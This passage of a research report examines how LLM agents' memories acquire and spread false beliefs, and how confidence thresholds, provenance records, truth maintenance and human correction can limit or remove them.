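The check worked less well on real conversations. Zhang and Li planted one false version of each of 91 facts in two collections of dialogue. With Qwen2.5-32B, 34% of the facts the check admitted from the first collection and 37% from the second were false. The check also rejected 42% of the correct facts in the first collection, where evidence was often indirect or spread over many turns, but only 7% in the second, where people stated facts about themselves plainly.

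This test was easier than the task would be in practice, because the researchers had already put the correct facts in memory and the model could compare each candidate with them. When a user mentions an allergy for the first time, the system has no correct record to check it against.

A stronger model might do better as the checker. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, GPT-5.5 screened the lessons that Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote about online shopping tasks. Screening raised the success rate of an agent that relied on stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the Anti-Persistence agent, which normally discards its guidance after each task, was given the lessons GPT-5.5 selected, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

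Screening can therefore improve a store without making it worth having. GPT-5.5 judged whether each lesson was good enough to keep, but a lesson's value also depended on what else the agent could use. A sound general lesson may do harm if it competes with advice written for the current task. The selected lessons also stayed fixed in the second test, which may have contributed to the loss. With 100 test tasks and no published margins of error, the 7-point gain is less certain than the 12-point loss.

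### The cost of a high threshold

Raising the threshold usually increases precision, but it also excludes true beliefs. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 candidates, 800 of them true:

| Threshold | True beliefs admitted | False beliefs admitted | Precision | True beliefs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 760 | 120 | 86% | 40 |
| 0.7 | 680 | 60 | 92% | 120 |
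| 0.9 | 440 | 20 | 96% | 360 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 keeps out 40 more false beliefs but loses 240 more true ones, or six for each false one kept out. That may still be worthwhile if errors spread. In the earlier recursion, a false belief that passes on error at a rate of *r* = 0.9 eventually results in ten false beliefs, counting itself (1/(1 − 0.9)), compared with only one at *r* = 0.

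A high threshold can also preserve old errors. If the system rejects "The user lives in Bristol" because the user mentioned it only in passing, it keeps the false entry "The user lives in Leeds".

One confidence threshold may not suit every kind of claim. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026) studied a system at Meta that builds an initial memory from a user's existing content. They tested it on 100 invented people and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether the source supported each of 4,715 candidate claims. Gemini judged 77.9% of claims about values and beliefs to be supported, compared with 96.2% of all other claims.

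The researchers compared a single threshold with one that applied only to values. Coverage is the estimated share of important facts in the source that the memory still contained:

| Rule | Claims kept | Supported by the source | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 92.2% | 85.3% |
| One threshold for all claims | 81.8% | 93.8% | 70.3% |
| Threshold for values only | 80.3% | 96.0% | 83.3% |

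The confidence scores explain little of why the values-only rule looks clearly better. Values made up 21.5% of the candidates, and the rule discarded 19.7% of all candidates, so it must have rejected about nine-tenths of the values. Storing no values at all would have left 96.2% of the remaining claims supported. By the judge's figures, the rule removed roughly 200 unsupported claims and about 700 supported ones.

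The measured size of the problem also depends on which model judges the claims. In a smaller sample, Gemini found support for 84% of the claims about values and GPT-5 for only 62%, though they nearly agreed on everything else. Even without a new threshold for every category, a system should be much more reluctant to infer someone's values than to record where they work.

### Keeping doubtful beliefs separate

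A system can store a claim provisionally instead of fully accepting or rejecting it. NELL's knowledge base kept candidates, along with their evidence, separate from beliefs. A candidate could count toward a type check, but NELL retrained its extractors only on beliefs. It could therefore keep a candidate until it found more support, without training on it in the meantime.

An LLM agent could store "The user may be vegetarian; they ordered one vegetarian lasagne for a guest." It could ask the user before ordering lunch and avoid basing further conclusions on the entry. It would record that the user is vegetarian only after getting evidence that didn't come from the entry, such as a direct answer.

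This works only if the stored memory preserves the doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave Mem0 and LangMem ten casual remarks suggesting that someone had become an administrator. Both systems rewrote every remark as a plain fact. Kwon then tested how different wordings of the false claim affected five models' decisions about whether to give that person access to files.

When the memory read "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests, which included some that even an administrator couldn't make. The rate fell to between 0% and 40% with "Alice is probably an admin", and to at most 1% with "recorded but never verified". But "reportedly" had little effect on most models, and in a related test, a separate "unverified" label had no effect on two models.

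A general instruction to distrust memory prevented nearly all the wrong decisions, but it also made the models refuse to decide when the memory was correct. When three of the models could also consult a staff directory, they made every decision correctly. The directory was always right in this test, so the result shows the value only of a reliable independent source. The scenarios were also artificial. Some of the models were old, and newer ones may pay more attention to labels.

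Confidence can also decline as a memory ages. One rule multiplies the original score by 0.5 raised to the power *age/h*, where *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of two years, a score of 0.9 for someone's home city falls to 0.45 after two years. "The user is in Singapore" might need a half-life of a few days, while the score for a birthplace shouldn't decay at all.

Decay helps with entries that have gone out of date, but not with entries that misread the user in the first place. "User is vegetarian" was false from the start, but its score would fall no faster than the score of a true entry about someone else's diet. If the system counts each use of an entry as a confirmation and resets its age, the score may never fall far, because every vegetarian lunch would make the entry look new. Only a new statement from the user or another outside source should reset the age.

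### Thresholds that depend on the action

Whether a memory is safe to act on depends on the action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a shipping address that an agent stored 60 days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent can use the address to send ordinary printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable and hold the shipment if it can't do so.

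Some invented costs show how this works. Suppose the address really does have a 28% chance of being wrong. Checking it costs $1 and gives the right answer 95% of the time, and holding the parcel costs $10. If a parcel sent to the wrong address is lost, the cheapest choice on average is to

- ship immediately if the contents are worth less than about $15
- check first if they are worth between $15 and about $427
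- hold the parcel without checking if they are worth more

The last result arises because even a successful check leaves a 2% chance that the address is wrong, and if the parcel is expensive enough, that risk costs more than holding the parcel. A more reliable check, such as asking the recipient directly, would raise the limit.

Wang and colleagues built a gate that makes this kind of calculation before an agent takes an action with outside consequences. It estimates the risk of error from several features, including the memory's age, its source and whether it agrees with other entries, rather than treating the recorded confidence as a probability. It runs a check only if the result could change the decision.

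They tested the gate on simulated phone tasks in which they often changed facts after the agent had stored them. The gate spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and both policies approved every safe action and no harmful ones. In a second environment, a simplified version of the gate spent 21% less but blocked slightly more safe actions and completed slightly fewer tasks.

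Checking beliefs when the agent acts on them also catches those that became false after they were stored. It lets a system store a peanut allergy after one uncertain mention, because wrongly leaving out peanuts does little harm, but require confirmation before deleting the allergy. If only external actions trigger the check, however, the agent can still use a doubtful belief to write new ones, so the system needs to check writes to memory too.

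## Provenance and the removal of a false belief

No confidence threshold stops every error, so some false beliefs will get into the store and need to be removed later. By the time someone notices that "User is vegetarian" is false, the agent may have used it to write other entries, and deleting the original doesn't change those. To find them, the system needs provenance, a record of where each belief came from and which other beliefs it depends on.

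### What the record contains

A label such as "source: chat" is too vague to help. AAIF suggests that a memory may need to carry its source, its writer, the time of the observation, whether anyone has verified it, and whether a later entry has replaced it. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) also recommends keeping the reason behind each claim. For the false entry about the user's diet, the record might look like this:

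| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Belief | B1: The user is vegetarian |
| Source passage | "Add a vegetarian lasagne to the order, my colleague Tom is coming" |
| Location | Conversation 118, message 4 |
| Asserted by | The agent, as an inference from the user's request |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 11:42 |
| Written by | Model A, version 2, with extraction prompt 12 |
| Derived from | Message 4 |
| Also in the prompt | No other beliefs |
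| Status | Current, never confirmed |

Anyone who reads the source passage next to the belief can see that the guest was Tom. The "asserted by" field keeps the agent from later treating its own inference as something the user said. If prompt 12 confuses guests with users, the system can list every entry written with that prompt. The record also separates what the model relied on from the rest of its prompt.

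### Misreadings and mistaken sources

A false belief can come from a misreading or from a source that was itself wrong. Google researchers collecting facts from the web had to distinguish errors made by their extraction software from errors on the pages themselves. In *Knowledge Vault* (2014), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues ran several kinds of extractor over web pages and combined the results with an existing database to estimate how likely each fact was to be true.

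*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015) estimated the errors made by programs that extract claims from web pages separately from the errors on the pages themselves. If one extractor finds a claim on a page and other extractors that usually find such claims don't, the first has probably misread the page. If most of them find the claim but it contradicts many reliable pages, the page is probably wrong. The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

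Suppose a system extracts 100 facts from a page and ten are false, eight because the extractor misread the page and two because the page was wrong. If the system attributes all ten errors to the page, it will rate the page as far less reliable than it is.

Whether an error came from the user or the model affects what an agent should check next. The user's message about Tom was accurate, so the agent should recheck other entries written by the same model. If the user says a meeting is on Tuesday when it is on Thursday, and the model reads the message correctly, rereading it will only confirm Tuesday, so the agent needs to check a calendar. Comparing extractors works only if they make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

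### Truth maintenance

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons, or justifications, for each belief and updates the beliefs when the reasons change. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) explains that such a system keeps a belief while at least one independent justification remains and abandons it when the last one fails.

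Suppose an agent has five beliefs, and Verde is a café near the user's office:

| Belief | Justifications | After retracting B1 |
|---|---|---|
| B1: The user is vegetarian | The message about the lasagne | Removed |
| B2: The user doesn't eat fish | B1 | Removed |
| B3: Verde serves only vegetarian food | Verde's online menu | Kept |
| B4: Verde suits the user for lunch | B1 and B3 together, or the user's remark "I love the soup at Verde" | Kept |
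| B5: Leave the sushi bar out of suggestions | B2 | Removed |

When someone points out that the lasagne was for Tom, the system removes the justification for B1. B2 depended on B1 alone, so the system removes it, and then B5 for the same reason. B4 loses one justification but keeps the other, because the user's remark about the soup doesn't depend on B1.

If the agent deleted only B1, it would still avoid sushi for a user who may like it. Deleting every belief ever derived using B1 would also remove B4, even though the user had supported B4 directly.

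Doyle writes each justification as (*I*, *O*, *c*). The system must hold belief *c* if it holds every belief in *I* and none in *O*. For B4's first justification, *I* contains B1 and B3, and *O* is empty. The *O* list is useful for default assumptions. "The standard menu is fine" could have "The user has a food allergy" in its *O* list, so the system would withdraw the assumption when it learned of an allergy.

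Justifications must not be circular. Suppose a nightly summary step reads "The user doesn't eat fish" and records it as a second justification for "The user is vegetarian". If the system then withdraws the message about the lasagne, the two beliefs still support each other. Doyle's rule removes both, because neither has a chain of reasons that starts outside the circle.

Doyle contrasts this with the coherence approach, in which an agent keeps a belief as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs, wherever it came from. An agent without provenance has little besides that fit to judge a belief by, and B1, B2 and B5 fit together perfectly.

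### What deletion leaves behind

*More Memory, Worse Agents* sets out what happens when a system deletes stored rules without following their consequences. Let *S* be the stored rules, *D* the rules descended from a particular bad one, and *M* the recorded episodes. If the system deletes a set of rules *R*, then

- *S* becomes *S* without *R*
- *D* becomes *D* without *R*
- *M* stays the same.

If *R* contains only the bad rule, *D* loses nothing, because a rule isn't its own descendant. The episodes that the rule shaped also remain, so error reproduction is still possible. This follows from the definitions. The damage need not be permanent, since the system can delete the descendants too, but only if it knows which ones they are.

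In Doyle's system, a program applied explicit rules and recorded which beliefs each one used, so a conclusion could be traced to the beliefs behind it. A language model keeps no such record unless a developer asks for one. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had a model produce this record and checked its accuracy.

Choudhary had Claude Sonnet build a database of linked facts from the abstracts of 300 cancer research papers, including 61 that journals had retracted. The database also contained facts that followed from other facts, decisions that two names meant the same thing, and summaries. For each name match and summary, the model had to write a "receipt" listing alternative sets of source statements, each supposedly enough to support the item on its own. When a source is removed, the item stays if at least one set doesn't rely on that source. Assumption-based truth maintenance,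 which Johan de Kleer introduced in 1986, labels beliefs the same way.

Choudhary then withdrew either the retracted papers or every statement that used one particular type of relation. A search counted as contaminated if its top ten results included an item that the model no longer produced from the remaining evidence:

| Clean-up method | Retracted papers | Withdrawn relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 36.8% |
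| Delete the directly extracted facts | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Follow the receipts | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follow the receipts, but delete every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Deleting the direct facts barely helped, because most of the contamination was in items derived from them. A simpler rule, deleting everything with any link to a withdrawn source, eliminated contamination but lost up to 1.6 percentage points of the results that should have remained. Most of the benefit therefore came from recording the links at all, while the alternative sets mainly prevented unnecessary deletions.

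Comparing the old database with one rebuilt without the retracted papers couldn't show which changes were due to the retractions. *MemShift* (2026) notes that software tools can rebuild reliably because the same input always gives the same output, but Choudhary's model gave different output each time. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

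The receipts were sometimes wrong. To check them, Choudhary showed the model only the remaining evidence and asked five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Receipts for name matches were right 68% of the time for the retracted papers and 85% for the withdrawn relation, but receipts for summaries were right 33% and 36% of the time. In every summary error, the system kept material it should have removed. The model had listed evidence for individual sentences, and the system treated each set as support for the whole summary.

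With a separate receipt for each sentence, accuracy rose to 100% and 88%. The summaries went from 181 sentences averaging 16 words to 857 averaging seven, so they read more like lists of facts. The receipts took up about a quarter of the database's storage, and Choudhary estimates that writing them cost about $0.30. That partly answers the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's old objection that keeping track of reasons takes too many resources. But the test covered only 300 abstracts, and a database that grows for years could behave differently.

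Provenance also helps with beliefs that were true when the agent wrote them. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that checks a software library before publishing it. The library passes because it uses a model that passed, and the model passed because its signing key was valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. When the user asks to publish the library, the agent finds only the note that the library passed.

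The Tether system records what each check depended on when the agent makes the check. If anything in that chain of dependencies later fails, Tether shows the result as unsettled, and the agent checks again. In simulated conversations, agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on. Agents with Tether published 0.3% of such items and needed 37% fewer checks than if they had verified everything. Treating every old result as unsettled after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

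Tether did this well only when users stated the dependencies in the same session as the check. When the dependencies came up in separate sessions, Tether missed some of the links, and agents published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the failing items.

### Counting independent origins

Suppose the agent stores "User is vegetarian" after the lasagne order. A daily summary repeats it, the user's profile repeats the summary, and a later reflection cites the profile. The store now has four entries that agree, but all of them are based on one message, and the agent counts that message four times if it treats each entry as separate evidence.

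Counting the same evidence more than once can turn a weak guess into a confident belief. Suppose one user in ten is vegetarian, and vegetarians are three times as likely as other people to order a vegetarian lasagne. The odds that a user is vegetarian start at 1 to 9. One order multiplies them by three, giving 3 to 9, or 25%. Counting that order four times multiplies the starting odds by 81, giving 9 to 1, or 90%.

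The remedy is to count independent origins instead of entries. The system follows the "derived from" links back to a source outside the store, such as a user's message or a tool's output. All four entries lead back to message 4, so they count as one origin.

The forty vegetarian lunches that the agent ordered because of this belief are harder to handle. They come from forty separate episodes, so following the links would give forty origins. The "also in the prompt" field solves this because it shows which lunches the agent ordered with "User is vegetarian" in its prompt, and the system can exclude those as evidence for the belief.

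That rule can be too strict. If the user says "I don't eat meat" during one of those conversations, this is new evidence even though the belief was already in the prompt. It isn't new evidence if the user only says "Thanks" after the assistant says "Since you don't eat meat". The system therefore needs to record which conversation a claim came from and who first made it there.

### Tracing errors to their start

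When a store contains thousands of errors, it may be quicker to find the entries that caused them. In *Diagnosing and Minimizing Semantic Drift in Iterative Bootstrapping Extraction*, Li, He and colleagues (2018) use the term "drifting point" for an entry that leads a program to errors from an unrelated category. They argue that a few questionable extractions in the early rounds cause most drift.

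One of their examples starts with a true belief, that a chicken is an animal. The program reads "Common food from animals such as pork, beef, and chicken". Because chicken is on the list, it assumes that everything else there is an animal too, and adds pork and beef as animals. Other drifting points are themselves false, such as "New York" in a list of countries. The program should delete New York and whatever it learned from it, but it should keep chicken and undo only the misreadings.

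Li and colleagues trained a classifier to find drifting points. Its clues included whether the items an entry had brought in resembled those from the first round, and how many incompatible categories also contained the entry. When the program had used a true but ambiguous entry to interpret a sentence, they compared the scores of the possible readings. For the sentence about pork, "food" scored 2.47 and "animal" scored 0.53, so they withdrew the animal reading.

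They then removed the consequences step by step. The program keeps a count of the extractions that support each entry. Withdrawing an extraction lowers the counts of the entries it supports, and the program deletes any entry whose count reaches zero. It then withdraws whatever it had extracted using that entry, and repeats this until nothing else changes. An entry with other support survives, as B4 did. However, a simple count can't detect when two entries support only each other.

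The researchers tested this on 90.5 million pairs, such as "dog" and "animal", from a Microsoft project called Probase. Precision had fallen from above 90% in the first round to below 50% after five rounds. In a hand-labelled sample from 20 categories, the method removed 91% of the errors, and 97% of the entries it removed were wrong. It kept 94% of the correct entries and raised precision from 43% to 89%. Mutual exclusion between categories, which NELL also used, found only 16% of the errors. On two other collections, the method removed 90% and 86.5% of the errors, and 94% and 92% of its removals were correct.

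These results support the method better than they support the claim that the errors have few causes. The researchers labelled 3,405 drifting points and 5,979 errors, which is more than one cause for every two errors, although the labelled sample may not be typical. *Overcoming Semantic drift in information extraction* (2014) reports similar figures for an earlier version of the method, but it used the same 90.5 million pairs, so the two Probase results are not independent.

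### Tracing errors in language-model memory

An LLM agent's error may start with a bad extraction, a bad update or a failed search, and appear many sessions later. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the step responsible. They added code that records every operation in four memory systems, along with its inputs and outputs. The records form a graph that links each message to the memories and answers it contributed to.

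The researchers built a test set of 160 from 1,514 failures. For each one, annotators identified the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer, assuming every later step worked perfectly. They did this without rerunning the system.

MemTrace has a language model start from the question and the messages most likely to contain the answer, then follow them through the graph. A second version lets the model search the operations as text. The researchers compared both with a model that read the log all at once. With GPT-5.4, the results were:

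| Method | Right type of error | Right operation | Tokens per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log at once | 51.9% | 18.8% | 1.17 million |
| Follow the graph | 54.4% | 38.1% | 1.88 million |
| Search the operations | 53.8% | 46.3% | 0.30 million |

Tracing more than doubled the share of faulty operations that the model found, but even with tracing it missed more than half. Following the graph found more faulty operations than searching did in only two of the four systems. One was Mem0, where failures more often began during memory extraction or updates. There, following the graph found 59% and searching found 55%. In EverMemOS, where many failures occurred during retrieval or answering, following the graph found only 7.5%, while searching found 35%. A developer may struggle to get these results with a live agent, because MemTrace uses the correct answer to choose where to start.

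Even imperfect tracing helped improve a system. Deng and colleagues used it to identify which of Mem0's prompts had caused failures, then had an automatic tool rewrite those prompts. After three rounds, Mem0's score on a set of questions about long conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Without the tracing, the same kind of rewriting lowered the score to 44.7%. The result covers only one system and one set of questions. The rewritten prompts also improve how Mem0 handles memory in future, but they don't remove false beliefs already in the store.

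### Gaps in the record

A false belief can have a perfect provenance record. If the user gives the wrong day for a meeting, the record will accurately show who said it and when. Provenance can still help an agent find and remove false memories that someone planted deliberately.

Consolidation often breaks the chain of provenance. When a model merges five notes into one, it creates a new entry, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* treats as having its own identity and parents. If the system keeps only the merged text, no one can trace the entry further back. If it lists all five notes as sources without linking them to particular sentences, it has the same problem as Choudhary's summary receipts.

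It is also hard to tell which memories influenced a new belief. A system can easily record everything in the prompt, but the model may not have used most of it. *MemShift* makes this distinction when a user withdraws consent to use some information. The system must then find the entries that depend on that information, and a record of what the model read identifies them only approximately. If a model reads 20 entries before writing each new one and the system treats all 20 as sources, deleting one entry could remove many that never relied on it. If the system records only the sources the model lists, it may miss some.

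Recent designs haven't solved this. *TRACE* (2026) has a model suggest which older statements a new one might invalidate, then checks each suggestion against the original observations. For example, a change of destination might invalidate a travel plan, while a conversation about trains shouldn't. The model isn't guaranteed to find every dependency. *PACMI* (2026) applies truth maintenance directly to agent memory, but annotators supplied the links in its test, and extracting them from ordinary text remains future work. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that mistaken links can cause both missed and unnecessary revisions.

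Running the same tasks with and without a memory can show its influence, but testing every entry this way would take too many runs, so it makes most sense for beliefs that many others depend on.

Detailed records also create a privacy risk. If a user deletes a conversation about an illness, the source passage may remain in the provenance log and a summary in the profile. As AAIF points out, deleting the original doesn't remove the information if copies survive elsewhere. For logs of real users, Deng and colleagues recommend informed consent, restricted access, secure storage and, where possible, anonymisation.

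A provenance log can store a message's location instead of its text, so that deleting the message leaves no copy in the log. The log's links can still reveal, for example, that a medical appointment led to a change in diet, so *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* recommends letting users delete the links too. Before deleting them, the system should remove or revise every entry that depended on the deleted message, because it can't use the links to find those entries afterward.

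## What human curation can and cannot correct

A provenance record makes it possible to trace everything the agent built on a false belief, but only after someone notices the belief is false. If nothing else in the store or the agent's tools contradicts the belief, a person has to catch the error. NELL ran for years with this kind of help, and its researchers counted how much it received.

### How much help NELL received

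In NELL's 67-day run in 2010, people reviewed only the inference rules. Carlson and colleagues report that NELL learned an average of 66.5 new rules per iteration, that people approved 92% of them, and that the review took a few minutes. One rejected rule would have treated any blog in the media business as a New York newspaper.

Wrongly approving a rule could have added many false beliefs. Only 12% of the approved rules led to facts that no other rule had implied, but those rules implied about 70 such facts each. Even so, the review covered very little of what NELL learned, because rules were the only source for 1,914 of its 242,453 beliefs, less than 1%. Every other belief had support from the phrase, list or spelling extractor, and "persistent cookies" got in because no one was checking what those extractors had learned.

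People later marked individual beliefs as wrong, and did so 85,088 times over NELL's first 58 months, an average of 1,467 times a month, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Project members gave most of this feedback in the first two years, and visitors to NELL's website gave much of it after that. By November 2014, there had been about one correction for every 23 high-confidence beliefs, and about one for every 1,000 of all 89 million beliefs. These ratios give only a sense of scale, since people may have read many correct beliefs without recording that they had.

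Some errors also take an expert to spot. Anyone can see that "cloud layer" isn't a position on a sports team, but fewer people would know that Robert Kraut, whom NELL listed as a machine learning author, is a computer scientist in another field.

NELL received 31% of its feedback between iterations 100 and 166, at more than five times the rate of the rest of the run. Mitchell and colleagues think this burst probably made the iteration 166 version unusually precise. Because their test left out predictions people had already judged, any benefit must have come from NELL reading better after it retrained on the corrections.

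But they didn't train a version without the corrections for comparison. Iteration 166 was also the earliest version they tested, so its knowledge base had had the least time to collect errors. If the feedback was responsible, the benefit shrank after people gave less of it.

### Where ten minutes does the most good

Carlson and colleagues planned to give NELL 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day. NELL was adding about 3,600 beliefs a day, so a person spending ten seconds on each belief could have checked about 2% of them in that time.

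They suggested having NELL submit phrases for human review instead. "X are enabled in" would match only a few of the baked goods already on NELL's list. That could mean the phrase was bad, or that it led to a group of baked goods missing from the list. A person can tell which in seconds, and rejecting a bad phrase keeps out every word it would have added.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a store holds 10,000 beliefs, 1,000 of them false, and the system has learned 1,000 phrases, 50 of them bad. Each bad phrase is the only support for 15 false beliefs and two true ones. The other 250 false beliefs are isolated misreadings. A reviewer who is always right takes ten seconds to check a belief and 20 to check a phrase. The system can flag 30 suspicious phrases, ten of which are bad.

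| What the reviewer checks in ten minutes | False beliefs removed | True beliefs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 random beliefs | 6 | 0 |
| 30 random phrases | about 23 | 3 |
| 30 suspicious phrases | 150 | 20 |

Most of the gain comes from knowing which phrases to check. Checking random phrases would do no better than checking random beliefs if each bad phrase supported only four false beliefs. Checking every phrase would still not find the 250 isolated errors.

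Random checks are still the right way to measure a store's error rate. If ten of 100 randomly chosen entries are wrong, the rate for the whole store is probably between 5% and 18%. A sample of suspicious entries would make the rate look much higher than it is.

In an LLM agent, the equivalent of a bad phrase might be a belief that many others depend on, which dependency records can identify, or an extraction prompt that confuses guests with users. If the agent stores a guest's diet as "User is vegetarian", the user can correct that entry, but only the developer can correct the prompt. Until the developer does, the agent may make the same mistake with the next guest.

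People can also check some memories more reliably than others by reading them. A user can easily tell whether an entry saying they eat meat is correct, but it is much harder to tell from the wording of a lesson about using software whether it will help. In IBM's test, the 12 condensed rules "read well" but helped much less than the 191 untidy ones.

### What users can see and change

OpenAI lets users type corrections into ChatGPT's memory summary, or highlight a passage and correct it. A "Sources" list may appear under a personalised answer, showing what contributed to it, such as a past chat or saved memory. Users can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but doesn't remove the source.

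To remove something completely, a user has to delete both the chat and any memory saved from it, because deleting one leaves the other in place. The user also has to delete any copies in the summary, uploaded files and connected apps.

Claude's memories are short files, sorted by topic, which users can read, edit or delete. In Anthropic's example, a user corrects a company's old name in one file, and every new conversation then uses the right name. If a user allows Claude to remember sensitive topics, a notice appears each time it saves something about them. The user can then object, but Claude doesn't ask for approval before saving.

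Coding agents often keep their instructions and notes in text files. A team can put these files under version control and require someone to approve each change before it takes effect, so the reviewer reads a few changed lines instead of the whole file. AAIF warns that such files gradually fill with old decisions, duplicated facts and guesses, so a file can stay readable while its contents become harder to trust.

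### Whether people use the controls

Many people don't know there are stored memories to check. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Some thought memory lasted only for one conversation, while others thought it meant training the model on their chats. One wasn't sure the feature existed. Once they discussed it, participants wanted to approve what the system stored and to be able to edit and delete it.

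In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) watched 15 people try to use such controls. The participants all used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an AI not to keep something. The researchers built a chat assistant with 12 saved memories and eight past conversations. Each participant sent the assistant a message containing personal information and then had to imagine not wanting that information remembered.

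Only three participants found the page for managing memories. Seven told the assistant to forget the information or stop keeping it, and two deleted the conversation. One participant told the assistant to forget a phone number, then asked for the number to test it. The assistant said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

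The participants were motivated and had a specific task, so ordinary users might do worse. But they were using an unfamiliar prototype, and people may learn where the controls are in an assistant they use every day.

People seem interested in what an AI has concluded about them when they are shown it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences about themselves and reacted with more curiosity than distress. Most found at least one that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to use it. Some wanted the wrong ones corrected or removed. Because the tool found and displayed the inferences for them, the study shows what people might do with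 a good review page but doesn't measure how often they would open one.

Users can also make corrections in conversation. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes a user whose companion treated them as "introverted" in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. The user said explicit corrections could help. The study also describes a role-play in which a character's grades had improved over two years, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. Users may have to notice the same error more than once.

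### The right to have a record corrected

Article 16 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected "without undue delay". They can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of their own. A company normally has a month to respond.

The right covers inferences as well as facts that people supplied, because personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments. European regulators' guidelines on profiling likewise apply the right to the data used to build a profile and to the profile itself.

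The court also decided that accuracy depends on what the data is for. An exam candidate can't use the right to correct wrong answers after the exam, because those answers accurately record what the candidate knew at the time. By the same reasoning, a user couldn't demand changes to an accurate history of forty vegetarian lunches, but could demand correction of the conclusion "User is vegetarian" if it were wrong. The right is therefore easier to apply when a system stores what happened separately from what it concluded.

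The right to rectification in Article 16 of the GDPR is harder to apply to a claim such as "User is introverted", since no document could settle it. Such claims are common. In the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied, 52% of entries contained psychological information, mostly about what people wanted. One example recorded a fear of failure over career decisions. A company might keep an entry like this as a clearly labelled inference and add the user's objection, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy Article 16. Under Article 18, a person who disputes the accuracy of their data can require the company to restrict its use of the data while it checks.

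People need to know what the company holds before they can use any of these rights. Article 15 lets them request a copy, as the people in Dash's study did. Tom has the same rights over "User's colleague Tom is vegetarian", but he has little reason to suspect that someone else's assistant has stored a note about him.

### Approval without attention

If users had to approve each memory, they would at least know that it exists. But they may click "Save" without reading, and a high approval rate doesn't show whether they read the memories. NELL's reviewers approved 92% of its rules, which could mean that most of the rules were good or that the reviewers weren't strict enough.

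The closest evidence comes from a different task, removing personal information from interview transcripts. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), people interviewed by a chatbot could edit their transcripts, and those who received suggested edits from an AI removed more personal information than those who had to find it themselves. The paper attributes this partly to defaults, because leaving the text alone takes no effort. One-click suggestions make corrections easier, but they presumably make bad suggestions easier to accept too.

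A question that makes the user choose between two explanations, such as "Are you vegetarian, or was the lasagne for Tom?", should be harder to answer carelessly than "Save this memory?", which only requires a click. Showing the original message would also help. Developers could test whether users are reading the entries by occasionally including a deliberately false one, as long as the system never stores it.

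Some agents treat a user's silence as agreement, although it is even weaker evidence than a careless click. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with two language models. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86% to 100% appeared in memory as confirmed. For example, if the assistant suggests a vegetarian menu and the user changes the subject, a later reviewer may find a note that the user agreed to the menu.

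### Beliefs the user never sees

Even careful users can check only what the system shows them. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summary may leave out details, including some from sources it doesn't display individually, and that the list of sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. A user who corrects every line of the summary could therefore still miss something false. Claude's list is meant to contain everything it remembers, so users can in principle check all of it.

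Asking an assistant what it remembers is not a reliable way to check its memory, because the answer depends on what it retrieves and how the model describes it. Xu and colleagues argue that the system should produce a record users can inspect, showing which message led to a decision about memory and what happened to the information. Users could then check a deletion without relying on the model's account.

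### Accurate records and flattering ones

Human edits could make an agent's memory less accurate if people delete accurate notes they dislike and keep false ones they like. For example, an agent may correctly note that a user often underestimates how long work will take. The note would improve the schedules the agent makes, but the user may find it insulting and delete it.

There is some evidence that people want unflattering material removed. Xu and colleagues surveyed 146 users about 179 occasions when they had wanted an AI to forget something, including negative views of themselves, shame and stigmatised behaviour. But people can want privacy without wanting a false record. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), people were comfortable with accurate inferences about themselves 66% of the time and with extremely inaccurate ones only 27% of the time.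 The researchers didn't separate flattering errors from insulting ones, so the result counts against a general preference for inaccuracy but doesn't show whether people prefer flattering errors.

Users should have the final say over their preferences and over what an agent may remember. They are less reliable about how long their projects take, so if they dispute a note about that, the agent could stop using the note without recording the opposite as a fact.

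### Keeping up with the agent

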